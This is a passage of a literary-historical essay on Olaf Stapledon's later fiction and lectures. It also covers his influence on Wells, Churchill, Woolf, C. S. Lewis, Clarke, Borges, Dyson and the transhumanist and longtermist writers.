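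The narrator is an Englishman, bitter about the smallness of his life, who goes out one night and sits on a hill above his house. He finds himself drifting through space without a body. His first long stop is the Other Earth, whose people taste with their hands and feet and despise a class of slum-dwellers for their sour flavour. They have no music, so their radio stations broadcast tastes and smells. Newer sets stimulate the brain directly, so a factory hand can enjoy a banquet without food or a motor race without danger. Governments discover that they can leave the slums as they are and break a strike by threatening to close the studios.

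Inventors then work out how a person could stay in bed for life. Pipes would bring food and drugs, electric massage would replace exercise, and recordings would replace the performers. Children would never leave their cots, and the old could press a button for a painless death.

Stapledon gives most of the scheme's opponents bad reasons. The nationalists want fighters, and the great industrialists want slaves for their ventures, so they finance a fascist movement. Only a small, bewildered party objects as Stapledon would, because it believes people ought to be building a world community of awake and creative persons. The supporters of "radio-bliss" run the planet's most effective peace movement, since a war would postpone their plans. Their enemies provoke one anyway, and it destroys the civilisation. The narrator is confident that his own species would never go so far, which probably seemed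 ironic to readers in 1937.

He has seen all this from inside the mind of Bvalltu, one of the inhabitants. The two travel on together and pick up companions on other worlds, until the party becomes a single mind with many viewpoints. Whole planets are also becoming single minds. Advanced worlds begin to tap the energy of stars, move them and blow them up, without realising that stars are alive. The stars retaliate by destroying system after system. Peace comes when each side finds that it needs the other. The stars contribute an old serenity, and the planets contribute analysis and a charity learned from their own weakness.

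A mind of the whole galaxy emerges from this partnership. Stapledon specifies that this group mind is only the mind of each member, enriched by all the rest. Unlike the Martians' public mind, it depends on differences among its members, so the galaxy has to replace the kinds of world it lost in the war. Looking back over the history of life, the galactic mind decides that all the misery, from which it alone benefited, was "the little price to be paid for my future coming".

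Some twenty galactic minds then join together, hoping to wake the entire cosmos, but they are too late. Most of the stars are dead and usable energy is running out. The resulting mind describes itself as an adolescent in a decaying body.

### The creator and his other universes

At its best moment, this unfinished cosmic mind sees the Star Maker as a point of light too bright to bear. It expects to be welcomed like a bride, but meets the "aloof though passionate attention of an artist judging his finished work". It cries out that the creature is nobler than the creator, because the creature loves. Almost at once it takes this back, reasoning that a creator who loved his creature would only be loving part of himself, and that a creator's virtue is to create.

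That reasoning doesn't fit the rest of the book, where the Star Maker's creatures keep doing things he never intended and feel pain he has never felt, so they are not just parts of him. Stapledon describes the Star Maker's whole career in a vision that he repeatedly labels a dream or myth. The Star Maker starts as an infant god who can do anything except break the laws of logic. His first universe is a rhythm of sound and silence. In a later one, made of something like music, the themes begin to behave as if they were alive. When he first gives creatures minds, they fight until they have wrecked their universe, and he watches them suffer with "almost diabolical glee".

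The Star Maker learns from each universe and then outgrows it. In one, which has a heaven and a hell, he splits himself into a good and an evil spirit that compete for souls. Hell soon becomes overcrowded, and the good spirit has to enter the world and suffer to redeem anyone. Our own universe is his first mature work. He designs its highest moment of awareness early and leaves most of the physics until later. Stapledon writes of its inhabitants that he "loved them without pity", because their worth lay in being limited and struggling, and rescuing them would abolish them.

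In one of the later universes, whenever a creature faced several possible actions, "it took them all", and each choice started a separate history. Twenty years later the physicist Hugh Everett proposed a similar idea, now called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On his account, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch, with a version of the observer who sees it.

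Everett and Stapledon both describe a branching universe, but their ideas have little else in common. Everett's branches come from physical interactions, whether or not anyone is making a choice, while Stapledon's start with the choices of living things. The mathematics of Everett's theory also gives each branch a weight, which physicists connect to the odds of seeing that outcome, and Stapledon has no such weights. Everett was describing our universe, whereas Stapledon's branching cosmos is a different one, a curiosity that gets one paragraph next to a universe where creatures zigzag between dimensions of time according to the moral quality of their choices. The Star Maker's many universes differ from both kinds of branches because he makes them one after another and gives them different laws.

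The last universe is the finest, but the narrator nearly loses his faith because some of its inhabitants suffer terribly and never get the vision that would console them. He protests that such suffering "ought not, ought never to be". He recalls that he had accepted the pain of lesser creatures calmly, but these beings are his equals. He draws the moral line at his own mental rank, as John Wainwright does, and this time the reader can see how arbitrary it is.

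Despite this, the narrator worships the Star Maker, and admits that his worship is irrational. He considers several excuses, including that creatures are only figments and the Star Maker is tormenting himself, or that logic forces the evil on him, but none satisfies the narrator.

Stapledon was more definite about how this mood of worship should affect conduct. In the preface he calls religious experience "a mere sham and a snare" if it does not make people want to serve humanity. The narrator wakes on his hill, pictures the burning cities of Spain and the young men saluting Hitler, and chooses his marriage and the cold light of the stars as his two guides. He finds that the starlight makes the human struggle more urgent.

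### "Darkness and the Light" and "Sirius"

Stapledon followed one possible future in "Last and First Men" and two in "Darkness and the Light" (1942), which depend on whether a spiritual and political movement in Tibet survives. According to From the Heart of Europe's review, *Darkness and the Light, by Olaf Stapledon*, humanity loses the world to rats if the movement is crushed and eventually transcends itself if the movement survives. The reviewer couldn't recall any named characters.

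*Sirius* (1944) is a love story set mostly on a Welsh hill farm. Thomas Trelone, a Cambridge physiologist, injects a hormone into pregnant animals to give their young larger brains and finer nerve fibres. In one early puppy, the enlarged brain crushes the eyes, and Trelone destroys the animal. He settles on dogs because they are social and can move freely among people. His super-sheepdogs become famous and serve as cover for the real experiment, an Alsatian cross named Sirius, the only survivor of a litter of four.

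Trelone thinks hard about what he owes Sirius. He believes Sirius must grow up as the social equal of the Trelones' baby daughter, Plaxy, and that his foster-mother, Elizabeth, must raise him "not as a pet but as a person". Sirius should become neither servile nor arrogant, and should learn hardiness and a trade so that he can live independently. Elizabeth worries that such a divided creature might face a life of mental torture, but her husband does not.

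Sirius's upbringing succeeds, which makes his later trouble worse. He learns to speak in whimpers and growls that the family understands, and he loves poetry and composes music. But he has no hands and poor eyesight, and all his knowledge comes from a species that mistreats dogs. Trelone plans for him to herd sheep for a while, then live at the laboratory as an experimental subject and junior researcher. Sirius objects, asking, "Why did you make me without making a world for me to live in?" He compares himself to an Adam whose God forgot Eden and Eve. Trelone admits that it is his fault and promises to do his best.

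The promise depends on Trelone, who dies. It also covered less than it seemed to. Trelone gave Sirius affection and schooling, but he made no other dog like him and kept the secret so well that hardly anyone outside the family knew Sirius as a person. During the war the neighbours turn on the "man-dog". One shoots at him and then spreads a story that he is a spy. Sirius, who has always had fits of what he calls his wolf-nature, goes wild on the moors. He eventually kills a man who is hunting him and eats part of the body.

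Plaxy begs the village constable for mercy. The constable knows Sirius is more than an animal, but "in the eyes of the law that's just what he is, an animal". She wins a day's delay by arguing that Sirius is worth thousands of pounds, which the laboratory confirms by telephone. After the killing, even that argument fails. She finds Sirius and talks to him until he is himself again, and he tells her that he cannot belong among human beings and that "there is no other world for me". The Home Guard shoots him that night. He dies beside her at dawn, and his last words are that the two of them together were "worth while".

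Those words make it difficult to read the novel as an argument against ever making such a mind, since Sirius doesn't wish that he had never lived. Stapledon objects to making only one such creature and leaving his welfare to private kindness, when he needed companions of his own kind and some legal standing. Stapledon plainly meant the handless, short-sighted dog to represent the human mind as well, and Plaxy, singing over his body, thinks that Sirius stood for every awakening spirit.

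### "The Flames"

The non-human minds in "The Flames" (1947) are living flames from the sun, trapped in igneous rock and able to wake when it is heated. They want human help to live on Earth and offer spiritual guidance in return. The story is a letter that a man called Cass writes from a mental home to a friend who signs himself "Thos", after doubting Thomas. In the introductory note, which Hachette's *The Flames* reproduces, Thos refuses to believe or disbelieve the letter, because too many of Cass's wild prophecies have come true.

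According to the epubBooks summary, the flames are willing to control human minds to get what they want, and they confess to driving Cass's wife to suicide so that he would be free to work on contacting them. Even if Cass is sane, beings who can do that could also make him trust them. His conviction therefore can't show whether the flames are honest, lying or a delusion.

### World government and the peace congresses

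After the war Stapledon lectured widely, and atomic weapons made his old hope for a united world more urgent. Haldane had suggested that any species that gains atomic power before it unites must destroy itself. Stapledon agreed but thought unity was not enough, and changed the condition to "before it disciplines itself to the true values". He saw three likely futures: speedy annihilation, a world-wide totalitarian "ant-state", or a world that used science wisely. The ant-state would also be a world government, so he was asking for a particular kind, in which individuals could differ and develop.

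He thought America and Russia each held an important truth that the other ignored. He hoped that Europe, and especially Britain, might reconcile them by showing how to plan a society without losing liberty. He was not defending a party line. The biographical article *Olaf Stapledon* quotes him as saying, "I am not a Marxist, but I have learned much from Marxists", and adds that he called himself a socialist and belonged to the Fabian Society.

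In August 1948 Stapledon spoke at the World Congress of Intellectuals for Peace in Wrocław, Poland, where the Soviet novelist Alexander Fadeyev compared Western writers to jackals and hyenas. The following March he was the only Briton to get a visa for a peace conference in New York. The conference drew pickets, and critics called it a Soviet propaganda exercise. They were largely right about the organisers. Stapledon was not a dupe for attending, since he went because he thought the two sides had to keep talking, but he was generous in treating Stalin's Russia as the holder of half the truth.

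### "Interplanetary Man?"

Stapledon lectured to the British Interplanetary Society, a group of rocket enthusiasts, in London on 9 October 1948 at the invitation of Arthur C. Clarke, according to Centauri Dreams' *Star Maker the Philosophy of Olaf Stapledon* (2011). The published text, *Interplanetary Man?* (1948), is Stapledon's clearest statement of what he thought the far future was for.

Stapledon assumes that people will reach the planets within a few decades, if they don't destroy themselves first, and that they will probably find nobody there. He thinks a divided humanity would fight over the new territory, while a united one should improve the Earth before spending much effort elsewhere. It might then give Mars more air, water and warmth, or alter Venus, which would be harder but might make a better home in the end.

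The alternative is to alter the settlers. For Mars, Stapledon would start breeding from Tibetans, who already live with cold and thin air. Strong gravity on the giant planets favours small bodies, but these cannot hold a human-sized brain, so he proposes a four-legged human with its head set far back over the body and two or three trunks in place of hands. He is half joking, but he seriously warns that thoughtless "messing about" could ruin the species psychologically. He considers teeth and hair expendable, but not intelligence, good vision, co-operativeness or manual skill.

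Then he asks why anyone should settle other worlds. Settlers might want luxury, but he repeats his objection to the Other Earth, that people who never meet a difficulty lose the intelligence to deal with one. If the society's work will lead only to luxury, he tells his audience, "you had better all stop paying your subscriptions". They might also want power, which he compares to carving one's initials on a tree. He accepts a third motive, the fullest development of what he calls spirit. Different worlds would produce different kinds of humanity, each with its own view of the universe, and a "commonwealth of worlds" could learn from them all, as a good marriage draws on the differences between two people. Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, also finds the lecture's answer in this growth of diversity and of intellectual, aesthetic and spiritual life.

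The plan works only if such different beings can still agree on what matters. Stapledon is sure they will, and calls it "nonsense" to suppose that highly developed minds anywhere could permanently hold quite different values, because the ideal of persons in community is implied in being awake at all. But he excepts minds that are perverted or obsessed with some lesser end, which rules out almost any counterexample. The Great Brains were brilliant for thousands of years without caring about community, and he could class them as obsessed. *The Earth is My Footstool*, an essay on Wells and Stapledon, observes that Stapledon's superhumans and aliens never turn out to be beyond human comprehension. This makes his confidence easier to understand, because he was generalising from minds he had invented.

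His audience raised other doubts. One member found it hard to feel any kinship with the creatures proposed for the large planets, and Stapledon answered that he could accept any form of life that shared the fundamental values. Clarke thought the nearest stars might be within five or ten years' travel, but doubted that humanity could ever take part in a galactic culture, since a civilisation of even a dozen worlds would strain the human mind to its limit. Another member asked whether adapting some other animal for the planets would be better than remaking human beings. Stapledon, who wrote "Sirius", said no, because raising the animal to our level first would be too great a task.

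## Stapledon's readers, from Wells to the longtermists (1930–2026)

"Last and First Men" quickly found many readers. According to *Olaf Stapledon*, Penguin reprinted it among the first Pelicans, a series otherwise devoted to non-fiction. Several famous readers left letters or essays that show what they took from Stapledon. For others, the only evidence of his influence is that their work resembles his.

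### Wells, Churchill and Woolf

H. G. Wells was the obvious influence on *Last and First Men* (1930). In "The Time Machine" (1895) he had already split humanity into two species and followed the Earth to its last days. But Philmus's *Kindred Spirits* quotes Wells as saying "It is all balls to suggest" that the novel owed him anything, and adding that he wished it did. Stapledon, however, told Wells in 1931 that Wells had greatly influenced him, and that he hadn't said so in the book because nobody records a debt to "the air he breathes". Wells published a long future history, "The Shape of Things to Come", in 1933. The University of Liverpool mentions it straight after Wells's enthusiastic response to Stapledon, but the order of dates is weak evidence that Stapledon influenced it.

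Wells and Stapledon wrote to each other until 1942. They agreed about most political questions, including the need for world government, but disagreed about whether a scientific outlook was enough. When "Star Maker" appeared in 1937, Wells told Stapledon in a letter that he was still looking for "a formula for the whole universe" (cited in Canavan, 2016, *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*). Wells said that he himself had given up trying to swallow the Whole years before. Stapledon sent Wells a cartoon of himself as a jackdaw, "free, but uncertain", outside two cages labelled with religious dogma and Marxist materialism.

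Wells had a point, because nobody needs a theory of the cosmos to see that nations should stop bombing each other. But Stapledon worried about motive. In his lectures he said that science had given people power without wisdom and made tribalism both senseless and lethal. He thought people would give up tribal loyalties only for something they admired more, and he did not believe science could supply it.

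Winston Churchill used the novel in his December 1931 essay *Fifty Years Hence*, which Teaching American History reproduces. He describes a book he had read "the other day", without giving its title or author, in which fifteen or sixteen races of men rise and fall until one masters nature, lives as long as it likes and travels between planets. The literary scholar Paul Alkon identified the book as *Last and First Men*, as Langworth explains in *How Olaf Stapledon Inspired Churchill's Vision*. Langworth found no letters between Churchill and Stapledon in Churchill's archives, but the description fits so closely that the identification is safe, even though Churchill miscounted the species.

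Churchill asks what good all this was to the final race, since it knew no more than we do about why we are here. He concludes that material progress cannot comfort the soul, and that people need "the hope of immortality" more than ever. His question is fair, and Stapledon had already raised it. The Last Men do not know what the universe is for, and they are about to die, a fact Churchill omits. Stapledon has them face this without any promise of immortality.

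Elsewhere in the essay Churchill imagines factories growing human beings for particular kinds of work, and says it would be better to halt progress than "to be mastered by our own apparatus". He mentions Karel Čapek's robot play "R.U.R." at this point, and nothing suggests that he had the Great Brains in mind, though the passage could easily describe them and their servants.

Virginia Woolf wrote to Stapledon on 8 July 1937 to thank him for a book. She doubted that she had understood more than a small part, but thought he was grasping ideas that she had tried to express "much more fumblingly, in fiction". She doesn't name the book in the text that Gizmodo printed. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson believes it was "Star Maker", which had just come out, and he is very probably right. Robinson also argues, as Blogging Woolf (2009) reported, that "Star Maker" influenced her last novel, "Between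 the Acts" (1941). This is harder to establish, because Woolf said she had already been trying to express such ideas, so a likeness in her later work could come from her own earlier books.

### C. S. Lewis

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, was Stapledon's most serious opponent. In a letter of December 1938 he said that "Last and First Men" and an essay collection by Haldane had spurred him to write "Out of the Silent Planet". He thought both books had a "desperately immoral outlook", which he gave to his villain, the physicist Weston.

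Weston kidnaps a philologist named Ransom and takes him to Mars to hand over to the natives as a sacrifice. Weston argues before Oyarsa, the spirit who rules the planet, that life has an absolute claim to continue, so humanity may kill the Martians and move from world to world as each one dies. Ransom has to translate this into the Martians' plain language, which turns Weston's grand phrases into descriptions of theft and murder.

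Oyarsa then tries to find out what Weston loves, and the only answer left is human descent. Weston can't love the human body or mind, because he expects both to change, or any particular person, since he was willing to let Ransom die. He will sacrifice everyone he knows for beings about whom he can say only that they came from us.

In "Perelandra" (1943), Weston has given up humanity and now serves "Spirit", Stapledon's favourite word, though other writers on evolution used it too. Weston says he would murder or betray his country if Spirit required it. Ransom replies that the Devil is also a spirit. Lewis objects that if a cosmic purpose outranks all ordinary morality, its servants can no longer tell whether what they serve is good.

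Lewis applied the same test to "Star Maker". In a 1943 letter, he called the book "Star Gazer" and said that it "ends in sheer devil worship". The charge has support in the text. Stapledon attributes to the Star Maker a cold ecstasy that includes cruelty and "glee in the downfall of the virtuous", yet his narrator still worships. Lewis would say that anyone who worships a supreme being that isn't good can only be worshipping its power.

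The last book of the trilogy, "That Hideous Strength" (1945), contains the closest parallel to the Great Brains. A scientific institute keeps the severed head of an executed murderer alive with pumps and tubes, enlarges its brain and takes orders from it. The scientists think they have made the first immortal man, but demons are speaking through the Head. In his preface, Lewis says that one of the book's central ideas came from talking to a scientific colleague, before he met a similar idea in Stapledon. He doesn't name the idea, but the Head is the most likely candidate. He says he admires Stapledon's invention "though not his philosophy", and would not be ashamed to have borrowed from him.

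Stapledon's first Great Brain gains power because he is cleverer than his makers, whereas the Head that Lewis's scientists obey may have no thoughts of its own. They obey it because they have already decided that a superior intelligence deserves obedience, and they have no way to check what they are obeying. Stapledon would probably have agreed that this is a mistake, since his Third Men make much the same one.

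Stapledon also has a good answer to Oyarsa. In a lecture from the late 1940s, which Canavan found among his papers, he said that he was loyal to man "simply because Man is the best thing I know". If Martians arrived and proved better, he would put them first, which Weston could never say. Like Stapledon's Last Men, Lewis's Martians accept that their world will end, and Oyarsa rebukes Weston for being unable to.

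But Stapledon's reply raises Lewis's other complaint. Weston claims "the right of the higher over the lower", and the Fifth Men reason much as he does when they exterminate the natives of Venus. Lewis is right on this point. The rule in his books is that every rational creature is protected, whatever its rank, and Stapledon has no such rule.

The charge of devil worship is less fair, since Stapledon's narrator protests against the Star Maker's cruelty and never treats it as an example to follow. But he never explains why an artist who enjoys his creatures' suffering deserves more than admiration for his skill.

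### Clarke and Borges

Lewis sent the "devil worship" letter to a young space enthusiast, Arthur C. Clarke, who had written to defend interplanetary travel. Clarke's debt to Stapledon is at least as well documented as any other novelist's. He found "Last and First Men" in the public library in Minehead, Somerset, soon after it came out, and later said that it "changed my whole outlook on the universe". According to the University of Liverpool, he wrote that no other book had a greater influence on his life. He also invited Stapledon to lecture in 1948.

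Stapledon's influence is visible in Arthur C. Clarke's "Childhood's End" (1953), where the last human children join into a single mind and leave the Earth to merge with a cosmic Overmind. Clarke's version is bleaker in that the children lose their separate personalities and their parents can no longer recognise them. They resemble Stapledon's Martians more than his Last Men.

The University of Liverpool reports that two other science fiction writers, Doris Lessing and Brian Aldiss, each came across a copy of "Last and First Men" and were transformed by it. Aldiss later called "Star Maker" "the one great grey holy book of science fiction".

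Jorge Luis Borges reviewed "Star Maker" in 1937 and wrote a foreword for a Spanish translation, available in English as *Jorge Luis Borges' foreword to Star Maker* (2021). He guessed from Stapledon's many abstract words that he had read much philosophy and few novels or poems. In Borges's story "The Garden of Forking Paths" (1941), a Chinese author writes a novel in which every possible outcome happens, much as in one of the Star Maker's universes. The MIT Press Reader credits the scholar Dominic Moran with tracing Stapledon's influence on the story, and notes that Borges cited the relevant part of "Star Maker". Borges therefore knew the passage, though he had been interested in labyrinths and branching time for years.

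### Dyson and the light traps

In "Star Maker", advanced civilisations run short of energy and begin to capture the output of whole stars. Stapledon covers the idea in part of one sentence, in which every solar system is soon "surrounded by a gauze of light traps" that dims the galaxy.

The physicist Freeman Dyson turned it into a proposal for astronomers in a short paper in *Science* in 1960. He reasoned that a growing industrial society would eventually need all of its star's light. He calculated that the matter in Jupiter, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the sun, would form a shell two or three metres thick. Taking the planet apart would require about as much energy as the sun gives off in 800 years. (Dyson later explained that he meant a loose swarm of objects, since a solid shell would not hold together.)

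A civilisation that absorbs starlight must radiate the energy away as heat to avoid overheating. From outside, its star would look dark in visible light but bright in the infrared, at a wavelength of around ten micrometres. Dyson therefore suggested searching for unexplained infrared sources. Stapledon had noticed that the light traps would dim the galaxy, but he had not thought of looking for the waste heat.

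Dyson did not mention Stapledon in the paper, but in his memoir "Disturbing the Universe" (1979) he said that science fiction writers were wrong to credit him with the invention, and that "I took the idea from Olaf Stapledon". He had bought a tattered copy of "Star Maker" at Paddington Station in 1945. In an interview, he suggested calling the structures Stapledon spheres.

Stapledon may not have been the first to imagine a Dyson sphere either. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the hosts say that it first appeared in "Star Maker", but their timeline credits the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with a version of it in 1895. Dyson still got the idea from Stapledon, by his own account.

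### Transhumanists and longtermists

There is less evidence that Stapledon influenced a whole movement. Bostrom places him among the writers who took up the discussion that Haldane's "Daedalus" had started, and says that Stapledon and Wells got many people thinking about the future evolution of humanity. That is plausible, but Bostrom gives no examples. One may be Julian Huxley, who wrote to praise "Last and First Men" in the early 1930s and in 1957 proposed the word "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity can transcend itself. But the letter does not show that this belief came from the novel, and as a biologist, Huxley had plenty of other sources.

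Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) gives a fuller account of the setting. It opens with a quotation from Stapledon in which the perfected people of the future look back on us as "quaint prehistoric monkeys". It then traces interwar transhumanism through Haldane and Bernal. Both were socialists who thought that remaking human nature would remove the old limits on politics. Bell and Taillandier argue that transhumanism later moved from Britain to the United States, from socialism to liberalism, and from biology towards computing.

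They also find that most transhumanists put changing human nature ahead of designing better institutions, give scientists or entrepreneurs a leading role, and care more about humanity than about any nation. Stapledon fits the third description perfectly, the first quite well and the second poorly. His scientists worship energy until civilisation collapses, and the people who build the first Great Brain do it in secret, against the wishes of nearly everybody else.

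American transhumanists were reading Stapledon by 2001, when members of the Extropians list argued about the Great Brains. Among writers on existential risk, the historian Thomas Moynihan takes a particular interest in him. Hear This Idea includes "Star Maker" in a timeline drawn largely from Moynihan's book "X-Risk" (2020). Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, says that Moynihan much admires Stapledon, and complains that "X-Risk" never uses the word "eugenics". Harper cites a 1931 radio talk, "The Remaking of Man", in which Stapledon looked forward to eugenic improvement and warned that some accident might "disinfect the earth of the microbe, man".

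Harper is right that a history of these ideas should mention eugenics, because in Stapledon's circle the fear of extinction and the wish to breed better people often went together. People who want to prevent extinction today don't necessarily share that wish, and Harper does not accuse today's researchers of malice. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes the stronger claim that longtermism is the transhumanist programme of the 1990s under a more respectable name. Even if this is correct, it connects longtermism to Bostrom and the Extropians, and their connection to Stapledon would still have to be shown.

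Longtermism also has a more direct ancestry in utilitarian philosophy, which doesn't depend on Stapledon. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that, from a utilitarian point of view, failing to prevent human extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime, and Derek Parfit revived the subject in 1984. Bostrom's 2003 argument belongs to this tradition. He calculated that colonising our region of the universe one second sooner would make room for more than 10^29 additional human lives. But a catastrophe could prevent colonisation altogether, so he concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed.

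Stapledon thought on a similar scale. He noted beside the ten-trillion-year mark on one of his charts that the Earth would still be habitable "apart from accidents". In a speech on peace around 1948, he said, as a longtermist could today, that the planet might support life for millions of generations and that people now had a weapon that could end the species. He and Bostrom both expect our successors to be very different from us, and neither thinks this makes them matter less.

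Bostrom's calculation depends on the number of worthwhile lives, whereas Stapledon put the richness of mental life ahead of numbers. They also differ on how much would be lost if humanity died out. "Star Maker" is full of other minds, and in it Stapledon covers the whole story of "Last and First Men" in one paragraph and calls it "unimportant". According to Hear This Idea, many people now see the stakes as higher because astronomers have found no sign of anyone else, so humanity may be the only species in the galaxy, or even the observable universe, that can create art or respond to moral reasons.

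Longtermists want to prevent the loss of the future. Stapledon also asked his readers to accept it, and this is the sharpest contrast between them. In a lecture in March 1934 he said that "it should not grieve us" if life in the universe must eventually end. A character in his last novel, "A Man Divided" (1950), says that mankind has been infinitely worth while even if it destroys itself within months.

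A longtermist might reasonably worry that such acceptance weakens the will to prevent extinction, and Stapledon's moods sometimes support this worry. In one lecture he said that without a high purpose the alternative was suicide of the species, "and good riddance!" Canavan thinks the acceptance never really worked. He reads "Star Maker" as a depressive book whose consolations fail as soon as Stapledon offers them, and points out that Stapledon kept returning to the same problem until he died.

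Still, the 1934 lecture is about an unavoidable end, unlike the one Stapledon campaigned to prevent in his last years. Once the Last Men have scattered their seed, they can get no further guidance from Bostrom's principle, and Stapledon was trying to say something to people in that position. He admitted that he found this difficult, and in notes from the early 1930s he wrote the heading "How [to] face it all?" and left the rest of the page blank.

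### Scholars, a film and new editions

Literary critics were slow to take an interest in Stapledon. "Star Maker" sold only 5,000 copies in its first run, and Rebecca West joked that a later book read like "Paradise Lost" rewritten by the author of a railway timetable. In the 1970s Aldiss was still complaining that the guardians of English literature had ignored him.

This changed in the early 1980s. Patrick McCarthy published a study of Stapledon in 1982, and John Kinnaird and Leslie Fiedler published books on him in 1983. Philmus (1984) reviewed all three in *Undertaking Stapledon*. The University of Liverpool received Stapledon's manuscripts, diaries and letters in 1983. Robert Crossley used them, and interviews with surviving relatives and friends, for his biography of Stapledon (Syracuse University Press, 1994).

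Philmus thinks Crossley's most revealing discoveries concern "Sirius". Stapledon based the dog partly on Rip, a fox terrier he had loved as a boy and wrote letters to when it was away in Egypt. He modelled Plaxy on Evelyn Gibson, a younger woman he was in love with while married. Early readers couldn't have known that the love between Sirius and Plaxy had these private sources.

The archive also complicates the picture of Stapledon's views on race. Canavan found a passage in a draft of "Star Maker" where the narrator looks down at Africa under Dutch and English rule and hears a whisper that "The Blacks are waiting". Stapledon cut it, and in the published book Africa has only "vague dreams of freedom". The draft shows that he was thinking about the end of empire by the mid-1930s, although it doesn't excuse what he published in 1930.

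The Icelandic composer Jóhann Jóhannsson adapted "Last and First Men" as a work for orchestra and film, first performed in Manchester in 2017. He died in 2018, and the finished film appeared in 2020. Tilda Swinton reads the words of the Last Men over black-and-white shots of huge concrete monuments in the former Yugoslavia, with no people on screen. Jóhannsson leaves out nearly all the earlier species and keeps a dying humanity's appeal to its ancestors, so someone who knows only the film would not guess how much of the book is satire.

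American copyright in works published in 1930 expired at the start of 2026. Project Gutenberg released Stapledon's novel as a free ebook that July, and MIT Press has issued a new edition with an introduction by Matthew De Abaitua.
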